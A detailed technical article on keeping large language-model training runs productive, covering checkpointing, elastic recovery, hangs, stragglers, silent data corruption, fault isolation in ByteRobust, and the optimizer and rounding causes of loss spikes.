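Saving checkpoints to the memory of other machines avoids the slow transfer to storage. Google did this when training its first Gemini models on its own AI chips, called TPUs. According to *Gemini* (2023), the system kept several copies of the model's state in memory and recovered from an intact one after an unplanned hardware failure. The share of time the largest job spent on useful training rose from 85% to 97%. At 97%, 60 days of useful training takes about 62 calendar days instead of 71.

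*FFTrainer* saves a checkpoint after every step. Since all copies of a model hold the same weights, only the parts of the optimizer state that exist on a single machine need a backup. Each machine sends its part to a neighbour while the network is otherwise idle. In tests with four models, this slowed training by less than 3%, and almost no training had to be repeated after a failure.

In the same tests, recovery took 29 seconds, compared with 994 for an earlier research system. Most of the difference came from the 813 seconds the earlier system spent fetching software images and installing packages on the replacement machine, which any team can do in advance. Without those two stages, recovery took 181 seconds with the earlier system and 22 with the newer one, still a large improvement. But the experiments used 128 consumer GPUs in 16 servers, so they are weak evidence of how fast recovery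 would be at production scale.

Copies in memory protect much better against the failure of one machine than against failures that hit several at once. *FFTrainer* loses its backup if a machine and the neighbour holding its copy fail together, so it also makes a conventional checkpoint about every 500 steps. *FFTrainer* estimates a probability of at least 99.5% that copies in memory alone would suffice over 12 hours on 2,000 servers, but this assumes that machines fail independently. A rack failure could disable both neighbours, and one of Beam's power failures would have erased every copy in the cluster.

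Epoch AI estimates that a million-GPU cluster would need only about 480 spare servers, less than 0.4% of the total, if each repair took a day. Meta's planning study for 73,728 GPUs, by Quirk and colleagues, also assumes 24-hour repairs but reserves a much larger share. In one design, the job uses only complete racks of 72 GPUs, so a fault in one two-GPU tray puts the whole rack out of use. At the study's failure rates, between 4% and 5% of racks would be under repair at any time, and the plan sets aside 8.6% to cover days when more are down.

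The design that performs best leaves eight GPUs idle in every rack, so most faults don't require a new rack, and keeps 1.4% of racks as spares. More GPUs sit idle, but the rest can use the idle GPUs' share of the power and run about 3% faster.

In Meta's model, training is productive for roughly three quarters of calendar time, but the productive share falls to 66% to 69% when idle spares are counted as a loss. Almost all of the lost calendar time goes to recovery. The plan assumes that saving a checkpoint pauses training for just 50 milliseconds every 250 seconds, but there is a failure about every half hour, and each one takes a minute to detect and six minutes to restart from.

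The time needed to reconnect the chips grows more clearly with the size of the job than that of any other stage. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025), also from Meta, reports that standard NCCL needs more than four minutes to initialise on 96,000 GPUs, and that Meta's own version is up to 11 times faster. A full restart at that size may not speed up by that much, because the 200 seconds Salpekar and colleagues measured came from a version Meta had already customised. *FFTrainer* builds only the few connections each machine needs for its place in the job. In a simulation with 32,768 workers and no GPUs, connecting took 14 seconds, compared with 11 for a single worker.

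Reflection AI focused on restarts because it found that how often runs were interrupted depended more on the cluster than on its own software. Its engineers gave machines each other's network addresses directly, so they didn't have to look them up, and located the latest checkpoint centrally instead of having every process search for it. Some of the chips read the checkpoint from storage, and the rest received it from them. The engineers also kept compiled GPU code on local disks for the next restart. A service outside the training program wrote the checkpoints, so a save could finish even if the training program crashed.

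For the last fifth of the run's steps, Reflection AI relaunched it with all the fixes it had collected, and the ETTR rose from 73% to 92%. This is production evidence that engineering can recover a lot of time, but it does not show how much of the gain came from faster restarts, because the relaunch also changed alarm thresholds, checkpoint frequency and the detection of faulty hardware. The relaunched portion also lasted only 3.4 days.

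### Continuing with fewer machines

All of these methods stop the whole job. Elastic training avoids most of this downtime by keeping the healthy machines running, as Meta's fault-tolerant system does. Google has used it in production for Gemini 2.5. When hardware fails, the system drops the affected slice (a block of TPUs) and continues at around 97% of normal throughput until the slice recovers. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports losing tens of seconds per interruption, compared with ten minutes or more when the job had to wait for healthy machines.

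The run had several hardware interruptions an hour and still spent 93.4% of its time computing. At that rate, 60 days of useful training would take a little over 64 days, or up to 66 days if a slice were always missing. About half of the lost time went to routine reconfiguration after failures that the elastic system handled as designed, and the other half to rare cases in which the system itself failed.

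*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) reports that the run used several pods of 8,960 chips each, in more than one data centre. It compares the 93% with the 97% of the first Gemini, which used fewer chips. Elastic training kept the larger run's efficiency within a few percentage points of the smaller run's.

At Meta, Salpekar and colleagues tested their own elastic system once on 98,000 GPUs, split into 12 copies of the model. When they shut down one copy, the others stopped for about three minutes. Training then continued with 11 copies and lost about 100 more seconds when the twelfth returned. The total was 4.7 minutes, but the paper's headline figure is three minutes. The lower figure appears to depend on fixes for two problems, which had added 90 seconds, working as expected.

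With a failure every 18 minutes, the paper's method gives an ETTR of 80% if each stall lasts three minutes and just over 70% if each lasts 4.7 minutes, both much better than the 44% for full restarts. With a failure every 50 minutes, which matches the rate in Meta's 32,000-GPU job, three-minute stalls would give about 93%.

More and smaller copies would reduce the throughput lost with each failure, but every copy has to hold the full state of the model in memory. Meta has settled on 10 to 20 copies.

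*MeCeFO* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2025) gives up some gradient accuracy instead. When a machine fails, a neighbouring machine takes on its work too. To keep up, the neighbour skips the attention layers when it computes gradients and approximates the gradients for some other layers. Machines training other copies of the model still supply exact gradients. Throughput fell by only 4.18% under frequent failures, and the final model was about as good. The research experiment used a model with 7 billion weights, and a laboratory might hesitate to approximate gradients in a run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

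Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, is easier to keep running. In the reinforcement learning run for Beam, which used about 10,500 GPUs over four weeks, about 80% of the job's resources only generated attempts. The system could replace failed machines in that group while the part that updates the model's weights kept running. About 16% of failures hit the weight-updating part and forced a full restart, but little training had to be repeated because the run saved a checkpoint every two steps. Of 99 recorded failures, the system resolved 89 without human help.

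### Epoch AI's forecast

In 2024 Epoch AI argued that hardware failures will not limit the size of training runs. Its main example applies the checkpoint formula to Llama 3. If the storage system can save the model's 4.9 terabytes of state in 2.4 seconds, the best interval between checkpoints is about four minutes, and saving checkpoints and redoing lost training take up 2.1% of the time. For the same model, saving a checkpoint would take as long as the average time between failures only if the cluster had about 70 million GPUs, or 560 million with copies in memory. For models that grow with the cluster, Epoch AI finds no practical limit.

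Epoch AI estimates that loading a checkpoint took about five minutes for Llama 3, but its calculation leaves out restart time. Including those five minutes would add 2.8%, more than saving and retraining together. Restart time also changes the limit. At Epoch AI's failure rate, a run on 300,000 GPUs would fail every ten minutes, so a ten-minute restart would take up the whole gap between failures. Beyond that size, adding GPUs would slow a fully synchronous run, and OpenAI's Texas site is due to have more than 300,000.

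The other assumptions have held up better. In later records of large training jobs, the failure rate is within about a factor of two of Epoch AI's figure. Beam's 103 recoveries, for example, work out to about one per 30,000 GPU-hours, counting every cause. Meta plans for a share of spares more than twenty times Epoch AI's, but that mainly raises the cost of a run, not its length. Epoch AI also concedes that copies in memory cannot survive a disaster that hits the whole site, so storage checkpoints are still needed for that case.

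The forecast looks right so far, but mostly because laboratories have found ways to avoid full restarts, and the main calculation does not model these methods. With ten-minute restarts, a run on 400,000 GPUs with a failure every 7.5 minutes would be training only 26% of the time, and 60 days of useful training would take about 228 days. The same training would take 90 days with three-minute stalls and 64 with 30-second stalls. These estimates leave out retraining and reduced throughput. Google reports stalls of around 30 seconds in production, though on a smaller system with different chips, while Meta's three-minute figure comes from a single test.

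## Hangs, slow machines and silent errors that are hard to locate

A system can recover from a failure in 30 seconds only if it can identify which machine to drop. A dead chip usually produces an error message that points to it. Other faults produce no clear error, or first cause symptoms on a different machine, minutes or even days later. Until someone finds the source, thousands of healthy chips sit idle or keep training on bad numbers.

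Wan and colleagues timed how long ByteRobust, ByteDance's system for keeping training jobs running, took to deal with faults in two production jobs. Handling errors from CUDA, the software that runs programs on NVIDIA GPUs, took 93 seconds on average. But when the loss became NaN ("not a number", the result of an invalid calculation), recovery took 71 minutes on average and two hours at worst.

### Hangs

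The CPU in each machine queues work for the GPUs, including the collective operations, and the GPUs carry it out slightly later. All the GPUs in a group must run the same collectives in the same order. NCCL has no built-in check for this, so if one GPU skips a collective, the others wait forever.

PyTorch, a widely used training framework, has a watchdog thread that stops the job if a collective takes longer than a set limit, ten minutes by default, as PyTorch's *Flight Recorder* explains. Engineers call this an "NCCL watchdog timeout", although the limit is part of PyTorch. The process that reports the timeout is rarely the one that caused it.

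Liu, Wu and Thakore (2026), in *Leveraging Agents to Debug NCCL Watchdog Timeouts*, describe a typical timeout. Most processes are waiting in collective number 812, a few are still at 811, and one has stopped scheduling collectives altogether. That process left the training step early, perhaps because it hit an error that the others did not and its code caught the error and continued. The timeout message mentions collective 812, although nothing is wrong with that collective.

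Finding the cause of such a timeout typically takes hours to days, and sometimes weeks. Engineers have to align the records from all the processes, find the earliest point where they disagree, and work out which line of code made them diverge. That code could be in the model, the training framework, the data loader or the checkpointing system, which different teams often maintain. If the records lack enough detail, engineers may have to rerun the job with extra logging and wait for another hang.

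PyTorch's Flight Recorder keeps those records in advance. Each process stores its recent collectives in memory, with their type, data size, state (scheduled, started or completed) and the code that called them. When a timeout occurs, a signal over a separate connection makes every process dump its records, even one that is stuck. At Meta, nearly all of these dumps are complete. Matching the records by sequence number then shows which process is missing or different. Tracing that mismatch to the faulty code still takes a lot of work, which Meta has begun to give to an AI agent.

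Almost all the timeouts that PyTorch describes at Meta came from processes getting out of step, so a longer time limit would not have fixed them. In each of four training frameworks, more than 60% of timeouts began on the CPU side, for example when one process ran out of data an iteration before the others or took too long to save a checkpoint. Network and hardware problems caused 20 to 30%.

ByteDance's figures look different from Meta's. Wan and colleagues counted 26 hangs during one month in jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs. They attribute 21 to infrastructure and 5 to user code. But their infrastructure category includes software such as remote storage, and three of Meta's four frameworks train recommendation systems, not language models. So the share of hangs in large language-model runs that comes from broken hardware is uncertain.

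This share affects how many days a run loses. If a machine is at fault, the run can resume on other machines while engineers investigate. If the code has a bug, the run will probably hang again, so it may have to wait the hours or weeks that engineers need to diagnose the timeout.

*MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) describes how engineers could find some faulty machines in an earlier ByteDance system. Machines that time out while waiting log what they were doing. A machine with a defective GPU can freeze completely and log nothing, so engineers look for the machine with no log.

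MegaScale also monitors network traffic, which should follow a similar pattern in each training step. The system alerts an engineer if traffic drops sharply and starts recovery automatically if it stops completely. In a production run that restarted more than 100 times over several weeks, the system handled over 90% of faults without human help. Detection and diagnostic tests together took less than ten minutes on average.

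A shorter time limit would catch hangs sooner, but Borrill points out that silence alone isn't enough to tell whether a machine is slow or dead. At ByteDance, network cards sometimes dropped out for several seconds and came back. With the default network timeout, NCCL stopped waiting before the card returned, so the team had to set a longer one.

### Stragglers

Stragglers slow a run without triggering a timeout. The largest study of them, *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), covers 3,079 pretraining jobs at ByteDance from January to May 2024, each on at least 128 GPUs.

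The study estimates how fast each job would have run without stragglers. It takes recorded times for the operations on every machine, replaces them with the times they would have taken if equivalent operations were equally fast, and simulates the job again. If $T$ is the job's original duration and $T_{\text{ideal}}$ the simulated one, then

$$\text{slowdown } S = \frac{T}{T_{\text{ideal}}}, \qquad \text{share of GPU-hours wasted} = 1 - \frac{1}{S}$$

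Stragglers made 42.5% of the jobs at least 10% slower and wasted 10.4% of all GPU-hours. The worst-affected 10% of jobs lost at least 21% of their GPU-hours, and the worst-affected 1% lost at least 45%.

Within a single job, these percentages also apply to calendar time, since every GPU waits for the slowest. A 60-day run that wasted 10.4% of its GPU-hours would have finished about six days earlier if the work had been perfectly balanced, and many runs lose less time than that to crashes.

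The 10.4% figure is an average over many jobs, only 3.6% of which used 5,000 GPUs or more. Slowdowns did not clearly increase with job size, possibly because engineers watch the largest jobs most closely. The study had to exclude many jobs, including any that restarted more than 15 times, and covered 56% of the GPU-hours. Its method could not detect stragglers within groups of GPUs that share the work of a single layer, so the true loss may be higher.

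Faulty machines were rarely the main cause. Most of the delay came from the way the software divided the work.

| Cause | Share of straggling jobs | Effect of a fix in one test job |
|---|---|---|
| Too much work in the last group of layers | Main cause in 39.3% | 9.9% faster after manual rebalancing |
| Training texts of very different lengths | 21.4% affected | 23.9% higher throughput after redistributing the texts |
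| Python clearing unused memory at different times on different machines | Not counted | 12.6% improvement after synchronising the pauses |
| Faulty or misconfigured machines | Main cause in 1.7% | Not tested |

Text length matters because the computation in attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the others, grows with the square of the length. A single text of 32,000 tokens takes 32 times as much of this computation as 32 texts of 1,000 tokens. All the other machines have to wait for the one that receives the long text.

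These fixes have limits. After manual rebalancing, the last group of layers still took 55% longer than the others in the forward pass. ByteDance leaves synchronised memory clearing off by default because a badly chosen interval can make a job run out of memory and crash.

Bad machines were uncommon, but jobs in which they caused most of the delay took about three times as long as they should have, compared with 1.28 times for straggling jobs on average. An earlier study, FALCON, found that slow communication was the bigger problem, but it covered only 27 large jobs, on a shared cluster. ByteDance's cluster was dedicated to training and had ample network capacity.

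Stragglers are hard to notice because the slowdown is usually steady. In the ByteDance jobs, the typical step was as slow as the job's average, and 90% of steps were no more than 6% slower than that average. An alarm triggered by sudden drops in speed would miss this. ByteDance now runs part of the analysis automatically in a tool called SMon, which shows each machine's slowdown on a heat map. A single hot cell suggests a bad machine, while a hot row suggests an uneven division of work. In its first month, SMon helped locate faulty machines in three cases and uneven work in two others.

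Jiang, Lin and colleagues traced a gradual slowdown in one of their jobs to irregular memory clearing and certain PyTorch operations during the forward pass. These made some processes enter the last exchange of gradients late. The extra time appeared in that exchange, which suggested a network problem, although the network's bandwidth was stable. The speed stopped falling once the team had changed or removed the code responsible.

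The same team found that about 0.5% of machines were substantially slower during training, although tests on single GPUs had shown no difference. Borrill describes one way this can happen: a connection inside a server can fall back to its lowest speed, less than a twelfth of normal, without reporting an error. At ByteDance, a diagnostic tool slowed a job by removing a setting that had fixed the GPUs' clock speed.

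### Silent data corruption

Silent data corruption is even harder to notice, because the machine runs at full speed while returning wrong numbers. Error-correcting codes protect data in memory, but they don't check calculations. Many defects show up only at certain temperatures or loads, or after a chip has aged, so a machine can pass its tests and start making errors weeks later.

A wrong gradient from one machine enters the all-reduce, so every copy of the model makes the same wrong update. Comparing the copies' weights afterwards doesn't expose the error, because they still match.

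*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites Google's estimate that silent data corruption occurred every week or two while it trained Gemini. Meta reported six interruptions from silent data corruption in 54 days of Llama 3 training, or one every nine days. Both figures include only corruption that someone noticed.

Ma and colleagues studied 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests. They paired each one with a healthy machine and trained the same model on both. The software they used gives identical results on any two healthy machines, so any difference came from the fault.

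The errors in the gradients were small, reaching 5.1% of the size of the true gradient on the worst machine. During pretraining, the loss curves were nearly identical to those of the healthy machines, but the weights drifted steadily away from the correct ones. One machine worked perfectly for about 450 steps before its weights began to drift.

Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further for a particular task, sometimes went much worse. The loss spiked on several machines. On one of them the spike came near the end, and the model answered none of a set of reading-comprehension questions correctly, compared with 91% on the healthy machine. The models fine-tuned on the other machines were about as good as normal.

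These results come from short experiments on single machines, so they don't show how a corrupted gradient from one machine would affect a run with thousands of healthy machines. The error rate also depended on how often the researchers compared results. One machine rarely made errors when they compared after every part of a layer, but it made errors at every step when they compared only once per step, which kept its chips busier.

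Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, deliberately flipped bits during matrix multiplications while training models with up to 1.3 billion weights on one GPU. The resulting errors did little lasting harm in the forward pass but could make the gradient enormous in the backward pass.

Gradient clipping, a common safeguard that scales down large gradients, limited the damage. But if a gradient becomes infinite, clipping multiplies all the gradients by zero, so a single faulty chip could cause a large run to lose a whole step's work from thousands of working chips.

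The researchers also tested a detector that recomputes a step when the size of the weight updates changes suddenly. Without it, errors about once every 100 steps raised the final loss of the smallest model from 3.50 to 3.61, and each error set training back by 30 to 40 steps. With the detector, the final loss was 3.50 again, and training took about 1% longer.

Repeating the calculation takes far less time than a rollback, if it works on real faults. The experiment never introduced an error during the repeated calculation, whereas a defective chip might make the same mistake twice. It also introduced errors only in matrix multiplications. When Ma and colleagues tried checksums on matrix multiplications with their faulty machines, the checksums did not catch the errors reliably. Altenbernd and colleagues take this to mean that the real faults were probably elsewhere in the chip.

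Most testing happens when a machine is not in use. The cloud provider in Ma and colleagues' study puts machines through stress tests and a short training run with a known correct result. ByteDance runs a similar test with a small reference model, partly because NVIDIA's diagnostic tool catches only 70% of silent-corruption cases in ByteDance's clusters. Google scanned its spare machines throughout the Gemini run. Ma and colleagues suggest adding a copy of the model that repeats the work of a different copy at each step. This would catch errors during training but would need more chips.

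ByteDance has since also worked on detecting errors during training. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) draw on 35 million GPU-hours and conclude that existing methods either slow training too much or miss too many errors.

### Silent errors in software

A software bug can also go unnoticed when the hardware is working correctly. The slides for *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) give the example of BLOOM, an open language model with 176 billion weights that trained for three and a half months on 384 GPUs. Its loss curve looked normal, but weights that should have been identical across GPUs had begun to differ, which made the checkpoints invalid. The team took ten days to notice and four more to diagnose and fix the problem.

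The researchers' tool, TrainCheck, monitors the training process itself instead of the loss. It checks invariants, which are rules that should hold throughout a correct run. *Beyond Loss and Accuracy* (Jiang and Huang, 2026) gives two examples: parallel copies must stay consistent, and an optimizer step must change the weights. TrainCheck infers such rules, and the conditions under which each applies, from recordings of training runs, then checks them during the real run.

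In a test on 20 silent errors reproduced from real projects, TrainCheck caught 18 within a single training iteration, while existing methods caught two, according to University of Michigan's *Improving AI models* (2025). TrainCheck also found six unknown bugs in popular training libraries. In a case like BLOOM's, a check that the copies agree could detect the damage in seconds instead of ten days, although people would still have to find and fix the bug.

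TrainCheck missed two of the 20 reproduced errors, so a run can pass every check and still be wrong. It learns what is normal from earlier runs, so it could also miss a mistake that those runs share. And 20 errors is a small sample, so the 90% detection rate may not hold for new bugs at a frontier laboratory.

Other tools look for bugs before the main run starts. *TTrace* (2025) compares the intermediate values of a distributed program with those of a trusted reference program, allowing for normal rounding differences. *TrainVerify* (2025) proves mathematically that the plan for splitting a model across chips is equivalent to the original model. Neither would catch a chip that starts to miscalculate during the run.

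### How ByteRobust isolates a fault

ByteRobust doesn't try to find the exact cause before it restarts a job. Its designers reasoned that thousands of idle GPUs cost more than a few healthy machines removed by mistake. The system goes through a series of increasingly slow steps:

1. Small programs on every machine check the network, the GPUs and the operating system every few seconds. If they find a clear fault, the system removes the machine and restarts the job.
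2. If the job crashes without an obvious culprit, the system tests the GPUs, then the connections within each machine, and finally those between neighbouring machines.
3. If every test passes, it assumes that the fault was temporary and restarts the job on the same machines.
4. If the job fails again, it goes back to an older version of the program code.
5. If that fails too, it runs a smaller version of the job on groups of machines to see which group reproduces the fault.

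Across 19 jobs on at least 9,600 GPUs, the first step resolved 32.5% of failures, a simple restart resolved 22.7%, and reverting to older code resolved 9.2%. Only 1.2% needed the group tests.

The routine checks detect an operating-system fault in 2 seconds, a lost GPU in 10, a crashed network card in 30 and a dead switch in 60. Without them, these faults would come to light only at the timeout, after about ten minutes. Wan and colleagues mention timeouts of 30 and 60 minutes elsewhere, so the checks may save more time than this. But all these faults show up in a machine's own status reports. For a hang with no such sign, one of the system's triggers is ten minutes without network traffic, so detection may be no faster than with PyTorch's default timeout.

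ByteRobust then collects the call stacks of all the training processes, which show what each is doing. Most healthy processes should be at the same point. In one example with 16 machines, the first 12 had moved on to exchanging gradients, while the last four were stuck in three different operations. Those four held successive parts of the same copy of the model and were waiting for one another. It was hard to tell from the stacks alone which had failed first, so ByteRobust removed all four.

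This approach can save machine time. A job on 9,600 GPUs uses 1,200 machines, so stopping it for an hour wastes 1,200 machine-hours. Removing eight suspect machines for six days of tests wastes 1,152. ByteRobust also stores backup checkpoints outside the group of machines it might remove, so that removing the group doesn't lose both the original and its backup.

The group tests in the last step find a single bad machine in two rounds. For example, machine 13 might be corrupting data in a set of 24 machines numbered from 0 to 23. In the first round, the system divides the machines into six groups of four consecutive machines, and the group with 12, 13, 14 and 15 fails. In the second round, it groups machines whose numbers leave the same remainder when divided by six, and the group with 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails. Only machine 13 is in both failing groups. The method assumes that there is only one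 faulty machine and that the fault recurs in both rounds, which an intermittent fault may not do.

ByteRobust's best-known figures cover different sets of jobs. The paper's text reports 38,236 explicit failures, which have a clear error, and 5,948 implicit ones, which don't. These totals cover three months and 778,135 training jobs of all kinds, or about one failure for every 18 jobs. The paper's table adds up to slightly more, with 39,687 explicit and 6,096 implicit failures. The implicit counts differ by 148, the number of NaN incidents. Hangs account for 5,506 of the implicit failures.

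The 97% ETTR comes from production training on 9,600 GPUs, where Wan and colleagues followed two jobs. One trained a conventional model for three months, and the other a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, for one month. The cumulative ratio peaked at 97% in the three-month job, then fell slightly when engineers introduced new code for longer texts and the hardware failed more often. The one-month job had a lower ratio, partly because its more specialised code needed more changes.

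A 90-day run that spends 97% of its time training loses 2.7 days. The three-month job had 175 recorded incidents, so if they caused all of the loss, each took about 22 minutes on average. ByteRobust resolved 15 of them by using call stacks to decide which machines to remove. The 97% figure doesn't show how many days ByteRobust saved, because no comparable run was done without it.

Restarting quickly can leave the cause of a failure unknown. When one job hung during an evaluation of the model, ByteRobust removed six machines and resumed training. Background stress tests took several days to show that two of the six had defective GPU cores. Training continued during those days, which would have been lost if the team had waited for a diagnosis before restarting.

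The approach works less well if the tests don't reproduce the fault, because a defective machine may pass as healthy, return to the pool of spares, and disrupt another job. When a restart alone gets a job going again, the system has not identified the cause, and the fault may return. If the problem is a bug in the code, replacing machines won't fix it.

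## Why the training loss spikes and what prevents it

Defective chips cause some loss spikes, but the loss can also spike when every machine is healthy and the code has no bugs. These spikes come from the training method itself, so replacing machines doesn't help. A spike delays the run only if it doesn't fade by itself and the team has to return to an earlier checkpoint.

### Spikes that fade and spikes that don't

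Many spikes are harmless. *BioMatrix* (2026), which describes models trained on text together with biological sequences and structures, reports several spikes at both model sizes. Each time, the loss returned to its earlier path within a few steps without intervention. Checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike performed about equally well on held-out data.

*K2-V2* (2025), a report by the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, distinguishes narrow loss spikes from wide ones. While training a model with 70 billion weights, the team let narrow spikes pass and rolled the run back only after wide ones, because it had found that wide spikes sometimes hurt the model's performance on test tasks.

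The kind of loss spike that wastes the most computation is the one that *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) calls a time-bomb spike. The run seems healthy for most of its length, then the loss starts to rise and never recovers. By then the run has used most of its computing budget. Restarting from the latest checkpoint probably won't help much, because the cause has been building up in the weights for a long time.

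To count spikes, *K2-V2* measures how far the loss stands above its recent level, in units of its usual fluctuation:

$$z_t = \frac{y_t - m_t}{1.4826\ \text{MAD}_t}$$

Here $y_t$ is the loss at step $t$, and $m_t$ is the rolling median of the loss over a window of recent steps, about 1% as long as the planned run (12,500 steps for K2-V2). $\text{MAD}_t$ is the median distance between the losses in that window and $m_t$. The factor 1.4826 scales this distance to match the standard deviation when the noise is normally distributed. Any step with a score above 5 counts as a spike. Medians work well here because one huge loss barely moves them, whereas it would inflate an ordinary standard deviation and could hide the next spike.

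*K2-Horizon* (2026), the institute's report on its next family of models, uses the same detector. In one example, the loss jumped from about 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step, and training continued unaffected. The jump scored about 15, which implies a usual fluctuation near 0.012 and a detection threshold near 0.95.

The score measures a spike's height, but a tall spike can be harmless. K2-V2's monitor therefore used a different rule for automatic restarts, which required every loss over a fixed number of recent steps to exceed a floor and at least one to exceed a higher limit. The first condition screens out single-step jumps, and the second screens out a loss that is slightly high but steady. Both thresholds are absolute loss values, so engineers have to reset them if the normal loss level shifts.

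### How Adam's steps grow too large

The most detailed account of loss spikes concerns the Adam optimizer. It starts from a limit that applies to simpler optimizers too. Suppose the loss depends on a single weight $\theta$ and equals $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\theta^2$. The number $\lambda$ is the curvature, which measures how quickly the slope changes as the weight moves. The slope at $\theta$ is $\lambda\theta$, and plain gradient descent subtracts the slope times the learning rate $\eta$:

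$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\lambda\theta_t = (1 - \eta\lambda)\,\theta_t$$

The weight approaches the minimum at zero only if $1 - \eta\lambda$ lies between −1 and 1, so the curvature has to stay below $2/\eta$. With a curvature of 10, a learning rate of 0.15 multiplies the weight by −0.5 at each step, so the weight overshoots zero but still converges. A learning rate of 0.25 multiplies the weight by −1.5, so it moves farther from the minimum at each step.

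Adam adjusts the step for each weight. Apart from a correction that matters mainly early in training, its rule is

$$m_t = (1-\beta_1)\,g_t + \beta_1\,m_{t-1}$$

$$v_t = (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2 + \beta_2\,v_{t-1}$$

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t} + \varepsilon}$$

where $g_t$ is the gradient, $m_t$ the running average of gradients, $v_t$ the running average of squared gradients, and $\varepsilon$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by $\sqrt{v_t}$ gives each weight an effective learning rate of about $\eta/\sqrt{v_t}$, so weights with small recent gradients still make reasonable progress.

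Momentum, which averages gradients across steps, raises the limit on step size because overshoots in opposite directions partly cancel. The limit rises by a factor of $(1+\beta_1)/(1-\beta_1)$, which is 19 at the usual $\beta_1$ of 0.9.

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, describe how a spike develops:

1. As the model learns, the gradients in some layers shrink. The average $v_t$ falls, and the effective learning rate rises.
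2. The effective learning rate passes the limit set by the curvature. The steps begin to overshoot, and the gradients grow.
3. Growing gradients should raise $v_t$ and make the steps smaller. At first, though, they are still small compared with the older gradients in the average, so $v_t$ keeps falling and the steps keep growing.
4. The loss jumps.
5. The gradients become large enough to raise $v_t$. The steps shrink, and the loss comes down again.

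The decay rate $\beta_2$ determines how slowly the average reacts. A gradient's influence halves every $\ln(1/2)/\ln\beta_2$ steps, which is 693 steps at Adam's default of 0.999 and 13.5 steps at 0.95. At 20 seconds a step, that is nearly four hours at 0.999 and four and a half minutes at 0.95. A new squared gradient enters the average with a weight of $1-\beta_2$, so a gradient has to be about 32 times as large as $\sqrt{v_t}$ to double $v_t$ in one step at 0.999, but less than 5 times as large at 0.95.

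Bai and colleagues first tested the account on a single weight with a curvature of 1. The formula predicts instability when $\eta/\sqrt{v_t}$ reaches 2 × 19 = 38, and the loss spiked at that value for every learning rate they tried. With a lower learning rate, the loss still spiked, but only after $v_t$ had fallen further. In one run with a decay of 0.99, $v_t$ kept falling for about 60 steps after the weight had become unstable. With a decay of 0.5 and less momentum, the loss oscillated without spiking.

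An eight-layer language model with about 10 million weights, trained on synthetic reasoning problems with a decay rate of 0.999, had seven loss spikes. Before each spike, $v_t$ for some of the weights fell to 0.999003 of its previous value at each step. That is almost exactly the decay rate, so new gradients were adding almost nothing to $v_t$. Lowering the decay rate to 0.9 greatly reduced the spiking. Lower decay rates also made spikes less frequent in a model with 187 million weights trained on 100 billion tokens of ordinary text.

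The proof covers only the single-weight case. Most of the curvature measurements used gradients from the full dataset, without the noise from random batches. Bai and colleagues found that the measurements took too much computation for models much larger than 200 million weights.

Tian and Paquette (2026), in *Simulating Training Spikes of Deep Neural Networks by Layer-wise Random Feature Models*, tested a larger model, with 1.3 billion weights, at Google DeepMind. When they took settings that trained smoothly and raised only the decay, from 0.95 to 0.999, the loss began to spike. When they repeated the run with different random starting weights and the same order of data, the spikes came at different steps, but the ordinary ups and downs of the loss stayed the same.

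Tian and Paquette agree that a high decay rate can cause spikes but explain it differently. The gradient from each batch contains random error, and these errors add up in the weights like a random walk. In a large model their effects on the loss usually average out, but if the loss curves far more sharply in a few directions than in the rest, it surges whenever the random walk happens to point along one of them. They reproduced this in a simple linear model with very uneven data, where the loss spiked at learning rates just below the point where training fails completely. With more even data, training failed at high learning rates without the loss spiking first.

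On this view, the whole distribution of curvatures matters much more than the single largest one, which earlier theories emphasised. Bai and colleagues' measurements can't rule this out, because the random error had been mostly removed from them. But the rival account is also incomplete. Its simulations produced bumps of about the right size in some layers but could not reproduce the full spike in the total loss. The disagreement matters most for warning systems, because what they should measure depends on which account is right.

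A lower decay rate helps but does not always prevent spikes. Many recent language models use 0.95 or less, and the loss still spiked at 0.95 in K2-Horizon's models and in those that Chen and colleagues trained. Adam's average can lag at this setting too, but the other causes probably matter more here than at 0.999.

### Attention scores, the output layer and rounding

Attention scores can grow out of control. A model calculates how much each token should draw on the others by multiplying a query vector by key vectors, then using softmax to convert the resulting scores into shares that add up to one. Softmax uses exponentials, so if the scores become very large, one token gets nearly the whole share, and a small change in the model's weights can abruptly move it to another token.

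Chen and colleagues normalised the queries and keys in all their models to remove this source of instability, but the loss still spiked because of the output layer.

This last layer computes a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits. For the same reason, the gradients of the output layer add up to zero across the vocabulary, so plain gradient descent doesn't change the average logit. Adam divides each gradient by its own $\sqrt{v_t}$, which differs greatly between common and rare tokens. Its updates therefore don't generally add up to zero, and the average logit can drift further and further from zero.

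The drift is harmful only because of rounding. Most large runs calculate in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only two or three significant digits. If two tokens have logits of 2 and 2.5, the second is 1.65 times as likely as the first. If both logits drift upward by 300, they become 302 and 302.5. Bfloat16 can represent only even numbers between 256 and 512, so both round to 302 and the model treats the tokens as equally likely.

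Chen and colleagues tested whether such rounding causes time-bomb spikes by changing only the precision of the output layer. They trained models with 28 million weights on 16 billion tokens, about 28 times the amount usually considered optimal for that size. Models that stored and calculated the layer in bfloat16 failed first. Those that stored it in 32 bits but calculated in bfloat16, the usual arrangement, failed later. All five runs that used 32 bits for both storage and calculation stayed stable to the end. In the runs that failed, the rounding error grew by orders of magnitude before the failure.

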